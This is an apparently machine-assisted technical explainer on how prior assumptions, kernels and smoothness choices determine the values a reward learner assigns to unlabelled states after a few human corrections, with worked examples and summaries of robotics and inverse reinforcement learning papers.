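# How prior assumptions shape the values a system learns from a few human corrections

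## What a correction settles and what it leaves open

In reward learning, a machine learning system works out what a person wants from their feedback, instead of following an objective that a programmer wrote in advance. The feedback may be a demonstration, a choice between two answers, or a correction, where the person changes something the system did. Roboticists use reward learning to adapt robot arms to the people around them, and AI companies use it to train chatbots on human comparisons. A person can correct the system in only a few situations. How it acts in all the others depends partly on those corrections and partly on assumptions that its designers built in, knowingly or not.

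### One label, three reward functions

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table, and the cup passes over the edge of an open laptop. A person stops the robot and marks only that position as bad, with a score of −1.

A state is one situation the system can be in. Here, that means the position of the arm and the cup, and the objects around them. A reward function gives each state a number, called its value, for how good it is. The whole function is the learner's working version of the person's values. A correction is human feedback on one situation, and it can be a score, a push on the arm or a replaced action. A label is any human judgement that a learner records and trains on, including corrections and comparisons between two behaviours. An unseen state is one for which the learner has no label, even if the robot's camera has filmed it many times.

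At least three reward functions fit the person's label exactly:

| State | Bad only here | Bad near any laptop | Bad near any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marked position | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| One centimetre to the side | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Beside a second laptop | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Beside a vase | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Over bare table | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot with the first function shifts its path by a centimetre and carries the coffee over the laptop again. A robot with the second keeps away from laptops but brushes past the vase. One with the third takes long detours around everything and may have trouble putting the cup down next to a book.

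Many robot arms yield while a person pushes them and return to the planned path when the person lets go, so the push has no lasting effect. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, proposed that a robot should instead treat the push as evidence about the person's reward function. They point out that after a person pushes such a robot closer to one table, it will also move closer to a second table, where the person never corrected it. Whether the person welcomes the change at the second table depends on why they wanted it at the first.

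Losey and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of features, minus a cost for the effort the person spends on pushing. A feature is a measured property of a state, such as its distance to a laptop. The robot can measure the features, but only the person knows the weights. The laptop case needs three features, each equal to 1 or 0: "here" (the marked position), "laptop" (near any laptop) and "object" (near any object, laptops included). All three equal 1 at the marked position, so the person's label amounts to one equation:

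w(here) + w(laptop) + w(object) = −1

The correction gives one equation for three unknown weights, so infinitely many combinations fit it. Each function in the table puts the whole −1 on a single feature, but a weight of +1 on "laptop" and −2 on "object" fits equally well, and it makes the robot prefer laptops to vases. The learner needs another rule to choose one combination. A common one is to take the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which here gives −1/3 to each feature. The robot then scores the second laptop at −2/3 and the vase at −1/3, although the person supplied neither number.

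A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one function over another that fits the labels equally well. It includes the rule about small weights and the decision to use those three features. The interpolation prior, or "the prior" for short, is the part of the inductive bias that extends labels to unseen states. This includes extrapolation to states far outside the labelled ones. "Interpolation prior" is not a standard term. The nearest established phrase is probably the title of MacKay's paper *Bayesian Interpolation*, which applies Bayes' rule to fitting curves and other models.

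Larger problems have the same ambiguity. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) calls reward learning "fundamentally ill-posed". In its example, a robot watches one demonstration of handing over a mug. The person might want the robot to stay close to the human, to avoid the laptop, to do both, or just to move in curves. Each simulated user in the paper likes, dislikes or ignores each of five features and cares about at least one, which makes 242 preferences in all. Even a perfect correction, which changed only the distance to the laptop, would leave 81 of them possible.

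### Why no learner can do without a prior

A learner with no preference among functions cannot generalise at all, as a simple count shows. Suppose the cup has ten possible positions, each either good or bad, and the person has marked one as bad. The other nine can be labelled in 2⁹ = 512 ways, all consistent with that correction. For any unseen position, 256 of these make it good and 256 make it bad. If the person labels eight more positions, two ways remain, and they disagree about the last position.

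Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the general count in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With n inputs, k possible outputs and m labels, k^(n−m) functions fit the labels, and exactly k^(n−m−1) of them give any particular output at any particular unseen input. A statistician who starts out believing every function equally likely and updates correctly therefore still gives each answer a probability of 1/k at every unseen input. Results like this are called no-free-lunch theorems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) concludes that an algorithm that works from data alone must have some inductive bias, which determines where it does well and badly.

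People often generalise from three examples, and Ebtekar and colleagues give a case where the habit is easy to notice. An unknown function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18 turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0. But the function x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), in arithmetic that wraps around at 19, fits the three examples just as well and turns 0 into 9.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience alone cannot teach a system which functions to expect, because learning from past problems is itself a learning problem and the same count applies to it. They imagine creatures that each compute a fixed function and survive a day only if their output equals that day's input. After three days, every survivor has the right answer for three inputs. But if the first generation was a uniform sample of all functions, a survivor's chance of lasting through day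 four is still one in nineteen. Selection can strengthen a bias that was present at the start but cannot create the first one.

These theorems do not make all priors equally good. In the best-known version, every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no classification problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) object in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that this average counts every possible problem equally, and almost all of those problems are patternless. Real datasets, unlike random ones, compress well because they contain patterns. When the researchers reshaped tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images, networks designed for computer vision still generalised on them. So a bias toward simple patterns helps a lot in practice.

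Simplicity helps less when a system is learning what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study a learner that knows neither the person's reward function nor how rationally the person pursues it. Someone who wants the cup away from the laptop and pushes competently makes the same pushes as someone who wants it over the laptop and always pushes the wrong way. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a reasonable preference for simple explanations does not separate the true account from others that would serve the person badly. More observation does not help. The learner needs assumptions about how behaviour relates to wants, and it cannot learn all of them from behaviour.

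The philosopher Nelson Goodman reached a similar difficulty in the 1940s and 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry gives his definition: a thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Before t, every examined emerald is both green and grue. The evidence therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" to the same degree, yet they predict different colours for emeralds first examined after t. The date in the definition of "grue" does not by itself show that the word is contrived, because a language that started from "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need the date to define "green". Goodman answered that people rely on "green" because they have made so many predictions with it before. That describes the habit without justifying it, and Scorzato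 (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, notes that after 70 years no solution has wide acceptance. The robot faces the same problem, because "bad near a laptop until the end of the month, good near one afterwards" fits every label the person gives this month.

### Three causes of a wrong value

When a learner gives an unseen state the wrong value, the cause may be a mistaken label, too few labels or an unsuitable prior. Each needs a different fix, so it helps to know which one caused the error.

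Mistaken labels are common with physical corrections. Losey and colleagues found that people push noisily, especially on robot arms with many joints, and seldom change only the thing they mean to change. The robot then learns things the person did not intend to teach. Repetition helps if the errors are independent, but not if the person makes the same mistake every time. If a person gives the wrong score one time in ten and the errors are independent, the majority of three scores is wrong less than 3% of the time.

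Having too few labels is a different problem, in which the feedback is sound but gives little information about something that matters. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who demonstrates how to carry a coffee cup and concentrates on keeping it upright, while the cup passes the laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether the person is indifferent to the laptop or was just busy with the cup. In the paper's model, when the person pays no attention to a feature, every possible weight on that feature makes the demonstrations equally likely, so the learner needs feedback that involves that feature.

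An unsuitable prior can lead a system to learn the wrong reward even when the labels are correct and plentiful. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which a simulated robot brings a spoon to a person's mouth. A reward function trained on 52,326 comparisons predicted 97.6% of held-out comparisons correctly. Almost all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front. From that side, "keep the distance to the mouth small" and "move as far back as possible" rank movements in much the same way, and the network learned something close to the second. A robot that optimised this reward moved the spoon toward the back of the head and sometimes behind it. It succeeded 60% of the time, against 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. The high test accuracy did not reveal the problem because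 the test comparisons came from the same kind of movement as the training ones.

More labels of the same kind would not have fixed this, and a line of probability shows why. Let f and g be two reward functions that agree on every state in some region, and let D be any set of labels from that region. Both functions give D the same probability, so by Bayes' rule

P(f | D) / P(g | D) = P(f) / P(g)

The ratio after the labels equals the ratio before them, whether D holds ten labels or ten million. More labels make the learner more certain about the region but don't help it tell which function is right outside it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) found in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit demonstrations, comparisons and other common kinds of feedback equally well, even with unlimited data. Researchers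 call this partial identifiability, which *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines as the existence of multiple rewards that are equally plausible given the feedback.

Labels from new places can help if the learner can use them. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, tested this with a laptop that the robot should avoid and a harmless cup right beside it. They generated the corrections themselves, in varying numbers. When the corrections moved only the robot arm, every model learned to avoid the patch of table where the laptop and the cup had started out, and none learned to avoid the laptop itself. When the corrections instead moved the laptop and kept the robot's motion fixed, one model, whose inputs described each object's type and its position relative to the robot's hand, learned something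 close to the right answer. FERL, an earlier method whose inputs contained too little information about the scene, still could not learn to avoid the laptop itself. Labels in new places can therefore overcome a prior that ranks the right function low, but not one that leaves it out altogether.

### The choices a designer makes

Anyone who builds a system that learns from corrections sets its prior through a series of choices. Some may be software library defaults that nobody on the team has looked at. The order below matters because each choice limits what the later ones can do.

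1. Similarity comes first: which unseen states resemble the marked one? In centimetres, a vase next to the laptop is closer than a second laptop across the room. By type of object, it is the other way round. A kernel, a formula for how strongly the values of two states go together, is one way to write this choice down. The reward model that scores a chatbot's answers takes much of its sense of similarity from the language model it starts from.
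2. Smoothness is how abruptly the value may change between similar states. A learner that penalises abrupt changes will score the position one centimetre to the side almost as badly as the marked one. A learner that allows any jump has no reason to rule out "bad only here".
3. Reach is how far a correction carries before its influence fades. Beyond that distance the robot falls back on a default value, which is also somebody's choice.
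4. Features determine what the reward function can be about. Ngui and colleagues also tested a preference for avoiding the laptop only when the robot carries an open cup. FERL's inputs did not record whether a cup was open, so it learned the same rule for open and closed cups.
5. The last choice is where to ask next. A useful question concerns a state on which the remaining reward functions disagree. In the laptop case, one label beside the second laptop and one beside the vase would tell the three functions in the table apart, while a hundred more at the marked position would not. The robot that Merker and colleagues built looks for features that vary widely across a person's demonstrations. It then tells the person, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that take the laptop into account.

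## Computing values for unseen states with a kernel

Kernel ridge regression is a standard way to fit a function to a small set of labels. It is useful for studying corrections because one formula, the kernel, contains most of the prior, and a designer can work out by hand what value an unseen state will get. Its predictions are the same as those of a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that also gives an estimate of how uncertain each prediction is.

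A common formula for how strongly the values of two states x and x' go together is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x') = exp(−(x − x')² / (2ℓ²))

The kernel equals 1 when the two states are the same and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The length scale ℓ sets how fast it falls. The kernel is 0.61 at a distance of ℓ, 0.14 at 2ℓ and 0.01 at 3ℓ. In the examples below, x is a position on a line, but it could also be a list of features, such as the distances to a laptop and to a vase.

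### The fitting objective

Suppose a person has given the scores y₁, …, yₙ to the states x₁, …, xₙ. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, define kernel ridge regression as choosing the function f that minimises

(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²

The first term is the average squared difference between f's values and the labels. The second is a smoothness penalty based on the norm ‖f‖, which grows as f becomes less smooth. The designer sets the penalty's weight by choosing a positive number λ. Among functions that fit the labels equally well, the one with the smallest norm has the lowest total.

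The kernel determines the norm. If a function is a weighted sum of copies of the kernel centred on various states, f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), its squared norm is the double sum Σ Σ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). A formula is a valid kernel only if this sum is never negative.

The penalty discourages values that change sharply between nearby states. Suppose the length scale is 1, and one state must have the value +1 and another −1. The smallest squared norm that achieves this is 2/(1 − k), where k is the kernel between the two states. This is 2.0 if the states are 4 apart, 5.1 at a distance of 1, and 401 at a distance of 0.1. If both states must have the value +1, the smallest squared norm at a distance of 0.1 is only 1.003, barely more than for one state alone. So the learner can represent a value that flips sign within a tenth of a length scale, but it will do so only if the labels strongly support it.

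### The representer theorem

The learner searches an infinite collection of functions, many of which have peaks and dips far from any label. According to the representer theorem, the best function always has the form

f(x) = α₁ k(x, x₁) + … + αₙ k(x, xₙ)

It is a sum of bumps centred on the labelled states, so the learner only has to find n numbers. Kanagawa and colleagues' proof uses a special property of the norm. The functions in the search have an inner product, like the dot product of two vectors, and the value of f at xᵢ equals the inner product of f with the bump centred on xᵢ. The argument then goes as follows:

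1. Split any candidate f into g + h, where g is a sum of bumps centred on the labelled states and h is at right angles to all those bumps.
2. Because h is at right angles to them, its value is 0 at every labelled state. So f and g fit the labels equally well.
3. By Pythagoras' theorem, ‖f‖² = ‖g‖² + ‖h‖². Dropping h therefore leaves the misfit unchanged and lowers the penalty, so the best function has no h.

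The labels place no constraint on h, so it is set to zero only because the learner minimizes the norm. If the person dislikes the cup passing a vase but has never corrected the robot near one, the learner misses the dip in the true reward function at the vase.

The proof requires only that the misfit depend on f only through its values at the labelled states, so the misfit need not be a squared error. *A Generalized Representer Theorem* (Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola, 2001) extends the result to a broad class of misfit measures and penalties, which also covers learning from comparisons.

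### The prediction formula and the Gaussian process

Once the learner has only n numbers to find, the minimisation has an exact solution:

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + nλI)⁻¹ y

Here k(x) lists the kernel values between the new state x and each labelled state, K is the table of kernel values among the labelled states, I is the identity matrix and y lists the labels. With ten corrections, K is only ten by ten. With one correction, the formula reduces to f(x) = y₁ k(x, x₁) / (1 + λ), so the computed value is the label scaled down by the distance between x and x₁ and by λ.

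A Gaussian process starts from beliefs instead of a penalty. Before seeing any labels, the learner has a prior mean m(x), which is its default value for each state. It assumes that the values of any group of states follow a joint normal distribution, with the kernel as their covariance. It also assumes that each label is the true value plus an independent normal error with variance σ². Bayes' rule then gives a new normal distribution for the value of every state. Its mean is

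m(x) + k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

where the bare m lists the prior means at the labelled states. Its variance is

k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

If the prior mean is zero everywhere and λ = σ²/n, the posterior mean equals the kernel ridge prediction. Kanagawa and colleagues credit this result to a 1970 paper by Kimeldorf and Wahba. Raising λ therefore amounts to assuming that the labels are noisier, so the learner gives them less weight. A team using kernel ridge regression also makes the same assumptions as one using a zero-mean Gaussian process, even if nobody on the team thinks in terms of probabilities.

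The two descriptions still differ in which functions count as typical. Kanagawa and colleagues note that, with a kernel like the squared-exponential, a function drawn at random from the Gaussian process has no finite norm, so it falls outside the set of functions that ridge regression searches. Random draws are rougher than the functions in that set, but their average after conditioning on the labels is smooth enough to belong to it.

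Far from every label, the prediction returns to the prior mean. Setting this mean to zero usually means assuming that an unlabelled state is harmless. To use a different default in kernel ridge regression, a designer subtracts the default from the labels, fits the model to what remains and adds the default back to the predictions.

The variance formula does not include the labels y, so the learner reports the same uncertainty whether the person scored a state +1 or −1. With a fixed kernel, the variance depends only on where the labels are and how noisy the designer thinks they are, so it cannot show that the kernel is wrong. Kanagawa and colleagues also interpret the variance without using probabilities. With noise-free labels, the standard deviation at a state is the largest error the prediction can make there if the true function has a norm of at most 1. If the true norm is 3, the error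 can be three times as large. Labels can set a lower bound on the true norm but not an upper bound.

### The same correction with different decisions

Suppose a person has marked the position x = 0 with −1, and the robot's usual route passes at distance 1 from it. A detour known to be safe has a value of −0.5 because it takes extra time, so the robot should leave its usual route only if the predicted value at distance 1 is below −0.5. The table uses a squared-exponential kernel and a prior mean of zero.

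| Length scale | Assumed noise variance | Corrections at x = 0 | Predicted value of the route | Standard deviation | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.135 | 0.99 | Keeps the route |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.607 | 0.80 | Detours |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.485 | 0.84 | Keeps the route |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2 | −0.539 | 0.82 | Detours |

With a length scale of 0.5, the route is two length scales from the correction, and the prediction is −exp(−2) = −0.135. Doubling the length scale changes the prediction to −exp(−0.5) = −0.607, and the robot takes the detour, even though the person gave the same correction. How to choose the length scale and whether to use this family of kernels are separate questions.

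If the learner assumes that labels are noisy, all its predictions shrink toward zero. With a noise variance of 0.25, it divides each prediction by 1.25. It then values the route at −0.485, just above the threshold, so the robot does not detour. Even the marked position gets a value of −0.8. If the person repeats the correction, averaging the two labels reduces the assumed noise, and the robot detours again.

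Repeated corrections at x = 0 can't lower the predicted value of the route below −0.607 with a length scale of 1, or below −0.135 with a length scale of 0.5. In the second case, they will never move the robot off its route, so the person has to correct the robot at a position closer to the route.

The prior mean can also change the decision. If the designer sets it to −0.1, so that unlabelled states count as slightly bad, the third row's prediction becomes −0.1 + 0.485 × (−0.9) = −0.537, and the robot detours after one correction.

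These decisions are close, as the standard deviations show. The learner gives a 55% probability that the route is worse than the detour in the second row, and 49% in the third. A robot that acts only on the mean ignores this uncertainty. Levine, Popović and Koltun suggest in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* that a robot could instead act conservatively and avoid regions where the reward has high variance.

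A simple version of that idea subtracts a standard deviation from each predicted value. In the second row, the route then scores −0.607 − 0.795 = −1.40, and the safe detour scores much higher. But suppose the detour also runs through unlabelled states, far from the correction. Its predicted value is 0, its standard deviation is 1 and its extra time lowers its score by 0.5, so it scores −1.5. The cautious robot now stays on the route near the correction, because it is less uncertain about that route than about the detour. This kind of caution works only if the robot has some labels for safe states.

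### Predictions outside the labelled range

Different models often give similar values between labeled states, because they have to pass through or near the same points. Outside the range of the labels, their values can differ completely. Suppose a person scores the state at x = 0 as +1 and the state at x = 4 as −1. One learner fits a straight line, f(x) = 1 − x/2, and another uses a squared-exponential kernel with length scale 1 and no label noise.

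| State | Straight line | Squared-exponential kernel |
|---|---|---|
| x = −3 | 2.5 | 0.01 |
| x = 0 (labelled) | 1 | 1 |
| x = 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| x = 2 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 4 (labelled) | −1 | −1 |
| x = 7 | −2.5 | −0.01 |

Between the two labels, the models never differ by more than 0.14. At x = −3, the straight line predicts a value two and a half times that of anything the person has approved, while the kernel's prediction is almost back at the prior mean. A robot that maximises the straight-line reward will keep moving left as long as it can, because the predicted value keeps rising, reaching 11 at x = −20. The feeding robot that moved its spoon behind the person's head had learned a reward with a similar fault. A robot that uses the squared-exponential kernel will stay near x = 0.

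Both models use the prediction formula above. The straight line comes from the kernel k(x, x') = 1 + xx', under which distant states stay connected. At x = −3, the squared-exponential kernel gives a variance of 0.9999, almost the same as before the person said anything. The straight-line kernel gives a more extreme prediction there, yet its variance is exactly zero, because it allows only straight lines and two noise-free points determine one.

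Either prediction may be reasonable, depending on what x measures. If x is room temperature and the person likes it cooler, a downward-sloping line may be right for several more degrees. If x is a position on a table, a return to the default may be more sensible. Designers can also combine the two. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, describe a reward that adds a weighted sum of features to a Gaussian process. The weighted features set the trend far from the data, and the kernel adjusts it nearby.

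Enough labels will eventually overcome a poorly chosen prior, but only if they cover the whole state space. Kanagawa and colleagues review results in which the squared error of kernel ridge regression shrinks in proportion to n^(−2β/(2β+d)), where n is the number of labels, d is the number of features and β is roughly the number of times the true function can be differentiated. No method can guarantee a faster rate for functions of that smoothness. With β = 2, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as many labels if there are two features, and about 11 times as many if there are ten. These results assume that the labelled states are a random sample of the whole space, but people make corrections where the robot has just done something wrong.

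### Early evidence from inverse reinforcement learning

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner infers rewards from the actions a teacher took, without ever seeing a score. Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, assume that the action taken in a state usually leads to at least as much total reward as the alternatives. They put a Gaussian process prior with a squared-exponential kernel on the rewards and look for the most probable rewards given the teacher's choices. They then use the Gaussian process mean to estimate the reward for any new state.

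Qiao and Beling tested this in a grid world, where an agent moves between squares toward a goal and obstacles may block its way. The agent moved in the intended direction 65% of the time, moved in another direction 20% of the time, and stayed put the other 15%. They gave the learner between 5 and 100 recorded paths, then measured how often an agent trained on the learned reward reached the teacher's goal in 1,000 new grid problems with random starting squares. The Gaussian process reward was more accurate than a reward built as a weighted sum of fixed functions, especially with few recorded paths, and its accuracy varied less.

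Agents also learned faster from the Gaussian process rewards. In a separate test, the learners saw the teacher's action in every square. On a 30-by-30 grid, an agent needed 35 seconds to find its best behaviour with the Gaussian process reward and 75 seconds with the linear one. Qiao and Beling suggest that the Gaussian process reward gives the agent more feedback along the way.

Qiao and Beling tested unseen states more directly in another experiment. A simulated car was too weak to drive straight out of a valley and had to reverse up the opposite slope first to build up speed. They divided the car's positions and speeds into 120 states and showed the learner the teacher's behaviour in only 60 of them. The kernel filled in the rewards for the other 60. A car trained on the result escaped in about as many steps as one trained on the true reward. This is encouraging, but if the 60 observed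 states were spread across the whole range, most of the others had an observed neighbour. The experiment would then be a test of interpolation and provide little evidence about states like x = −3 in the example above.

Levine and colleagues used much sparser data. They scattered coloured objects over a 32-by-32 grid and described each square by its distance to the nearest object of each colour. Squares close to both of two particular colours were good, squares close to only the first were bad, and all others were neutral. The system learned from paths of 8 steps. With 16 or more paths, the Gaussian process reward led to behaviour as good as the true reward did. Sixteen paths can visit at most 128 of the 1,024 squares, or one in eight. The learned reward also worked on new grids with the objects in different places, because the kernel compared squares by their distances to objects rather than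 by their positions.

A weighted sum of simple features cannot represent this reward. Suppose one feature records whether a square is near the first colour and another whether it is near the second. The first feature's weight must be negative, because being near only the first colour is bad, and the second's must be zero, because being near only the second is neutral. The sum then makes a square near both colours bad, although it should be good. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks that are hard for linear rewards. They expect a linear method to do about as well as theirs when someone already knows the right features.

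Levine and Koltun later found that the linear version of their method needed fewer examples than the Gaussian process version in a navigation task with 25 well-chosen features. But when they gave the learner only the position of a simulated robot arm's hand, only the Gaussian process version could learn the reward. The linear version makes a stronger assumption about the reward, which reduces the number of examples it needs if the assumption is right but causes it to fail otherwise.

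Demonstrations also give little information about bad states, because a competent teacher seldom visits them. Lee, Choi and Oh point out that most inverse reinforcement learning methods lack information near low-reward regions, and they add demonstrations of what not to do. A correction such as the −1 in the coffee example supplies the same kind of information.

A kernel can predict values poorly for unseen states if it measures similarity in the wrong way. Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, used a grid in which every square has a red or a blue dot. A square is worth +1 if its three-by-three neighbourhood contains four blue dots, −1 if it contains five, and 0 otherwise. Changing one dot from red to blue can therefore turn a good square into a bad one, while two good squares can differ in eight of their nine dots. A squared-exponential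 kernel that uses the nine dot colours as features would treat the good square as more similar to the bad one than to the other good one. The ordinary Gaussian process did reasonably well on the grid it had learned from, but on new grids it did much worse than a version that first learned its own description of each square.

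## Choosing how smooth the values are and how far a correction reaches

The squared-exponential kernel assumes that a person's values change very smoothly, with no corners or jumps. A designer can assume less smoothness or choose a different length scale. Either choice can change what the robot does in states that nobody has labelled.

### Penalising slopes or bends

Suppose a robot hands a person a mug, and x is the height of the handover. Waist height is 0, chest height is 1, eye level is 2 and above the person's head is 3. The person scores the first three heights 0, 1 and 0, and never sees the fourth. Two learners each choose a function that passes through these scores. The first minimizes the total squared slope, ∫ f′(x)² dx. The second minimizes the total squared second derivative, ∫ f″(x)² dx, which measures how sharply the function bends.

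The slope penalty produces straight segments. The function has to rise by 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and the penalty is smallest when the slope is constant. Beyond the last label, no data require the function to rise or fall, so it stays flat.

The corner at x = 1 would make the bending penalty infinite. Minimizing this penalty instead gives a natural cubic spline, a curve made of cubic pieces that join smoothly and continue as straight lines beyond the end labels. Here the piece from 0 to 1 is f(x) = 1.5x − 0.5x³, and the piece from 1 to 2 is its mirror image. The curve's slope at x = 2 is −1.5, and it stays the same beyond that point because a straight line adds nothing to the penalty.

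| Height | Slope penalty | Bending penalty |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6875 |
| x = 2 (labelled) | 0 | 0 |
| x = 3 | 0 | −1.5 |
| x = 4 | 0 | −3 |

The two learners roughly agree between the labels. The first treats a handover above the person's head as neutral, while the second treats it as worse than anything the person has scored. If the robot can wait for an obstacle to move, with a penalty of 0.5, it hands over the mug there under the first learner and waits under the second.

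The spline is probably right about mugs, but the same rule can be badly wrong in other cases. Suppose a person marks one bad position between two neutral ones, so the labels are 0, −1 and 0. The curve flips, and the prediction at x = 3 becomes +1.5, although the person never gave a score above 0. A robot that maximises this reward keeps moving away, as it would with the earlier straight-line reward.

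If the learner allows for noise in the labels 0, 1 and 0, both functions approach the constant 1/3, the labels' average, as the penalty's weight grows. The spline's prediction above the person's head therefore rises from −1.5 towards +0.33 with no new feedback.

### Matérn kernels

The Matérn family of kernels lets a designer set smoothness and reach separately. Its parameter ν controls how many times the functions can be differentiated, and ℓ is again the length scale. For a distance r between two states, the two simplest members are:

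- ν = 1/2: k = exp(−r/ℓ)
- ν = 3/2: k = (1 + √3 r/ℓ) exp(−√3 r/ℓ)

Functions drawn from a Gaussian process with ν = 1/2 are continuous but jagged. With ν = 3/2 they have a slope everywhere, and with ν = 5/2 they also have a second derivative. As ν grows, the kernel approaches the squared-exponential. The table uses a length scale of 1 and no label noise.

| Kernel | Value at distance 0.1 | At distance 1 | At distance 3 | Prediction at x = 3 from labels 0, 1, 0 |
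|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.03 | −0.14 |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.03 | −0.22 |
| Squared-exponential | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.01 | −0.55 |

The smoother kernels continue the downward trend further past x = 2. With ν = 1/2, the prediction at x = 3 depends only on the nearest label, at x = 2, so it is 0. As the length scale grows, the ν = 1/2 kernel approaches the straight segments and the ν = 3/2 kernel approaches the natural cubic spline. With an ordinary length scale, every kernel in the table returns to the prior mean far from the labels, which splines never do.

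Two kernels with the same length scale can therefore have quite different reach. In the earlier detour example, the robot changes course if it values its route below −0.5. It would stay on the route with the ν = 1/2 and ν = 3/2 kernels and take the detour with the other two.

### Choosing a length scale from a handful of labels

Software for Gaussian processes usually chooses the length scale by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density the model gave to the labels before it saw them. With a prior mean of zero, its logarithm is

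log p(y) = −½ yᵀC⁻¹y − ½ log det C − (n/2) log 2π

where C is the matrix K + σ²I from the prediction formula. The first term favours length scales that make the labels look typical. The second penalises those that spread probability over many possible sets of labels. The other common method, leave-one-out cross-validation, hides each label in turn and picks the length scale that predicts the hidden labels best.

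Both methods work well with plenty of data, but with one to three labels they give extreme answers or none. The table shows their results for a squared-exponential kernel with a variance of 1 and noise-free labels spaced one unit apart.

| Labels | Marginal likelihood | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| One correction | No preference | Cannot run |
| −1, −1 | Infinite length scale | Infinite length scale |
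| −1, +1 | Zero length scale | Zero length scale |
| 0, 1, 0 | Zero length scale | Zero length scale |

A single label gives no information about reach, because C is the same number for every length scale. If two labels are equal, the learner infers an infinite length scale, meaning that the value never changes and every state is as bad as the two that the person marked. Two opposite labels lead it to infer that neighbouring states are unrelated, so the corrections affect only the marked states. If people mostly step in when something has gone wrong, most of their labels will be negative, and the infinite length scale may be the more common mistake.

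The evidence behind these choices is weak. With a noise variance of 0.25, two labels of −1 are only 2.4 times as likely under an infinite length scale as under a zero one. A learner that uses only the best length scale acts as if it were certain of it. It could instead average its predictions over many length scales, weighting each by its marginal likelihood and its prior probability. With so few labels, the weights would depend mostly on the prior, so the prior should have a sensible basis, such as other people's corrections on similar tasks.

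### Gaussian Process COACH

In *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback*, Wout, Scholten and colleagues (2019) set their length scales without either method. They built on COACH, a 2015 method in which a person watches a system act and occasionally tells it to increase or decrease its action. COACH required hand-designed features, so the researchers replaced its models with two Gaussian processes and called the result Gaussian Process COACH (GPC).

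Wout and colleagues used two Gaussian processes. One is the policy, which gives an action for each state, and the other predicts the person's feedback for each combination of state and action. They assumed that feedback varies smoothly, so they gave the feedback model a squared-exponential kernel. They gave the policy a Matérn kernel, mostly with ν = 3/2, to allow roughness and sudden changes. A good policy may need to change suddenly, for example by pushing left in one state and right in a very similar one.

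When the person gives feedback, GPC moves the action in the direction they asked for. The step size is the sum of the two models' standard deviations and a small constant. If the person keeps asking for more, the action keeps reaching values with no feedback nearby, so the standard deviations and the steps stay large. If the person alternates between more and less, the action returns to values that already have feedback, and the steps shrink.

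In one version, the trainer set by hand how much each input counted. In the other, GPC scaled each input by how much it had varied so far. The remaining length scales were fixed at values between 0.1 and 0.7 that differed between tasks.

Wout and colleagues tested GPC on three simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. A simulated teacher gave feedback on 5% of the steps. The version with hand-set inputs beat COACH on the pole and the spacecraft, whether 0%, 10% or 20% of the feedback was wrong. On the pendulum it learned faster but ended up about equal to COACH. Automatic scaling saved effort but worked less well on the pole when feedback was wrong. With four human teachers, GPC and COACH did not differ significantly on the pendulum or the pole, but GPC still did better on the spacecraft.

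These results support Gaussian processes over hand-designed features. They provide little evidence for the choice of kernels, because none of the reported comparisons swapped kernels or gave both models the same kernel.

### When a correction becomes a spike

A robot's camera records thousands of states that nobody labels. Graph-based methods use these states to decide how far a label should spread. Each recorded state becomes a node in a graph, and an edge with weight wᵢⱼ joins states i and j if they are similar. The most common method, Laplace learning, keeps the labelled values fixed and chooses the rest to minimise

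Σ wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)²

This is the slope penalty with differences between neighbouring nodes instead of derivatives. At the minimum, the value of every unlabelled state is the weighted average of its neighbours' values.

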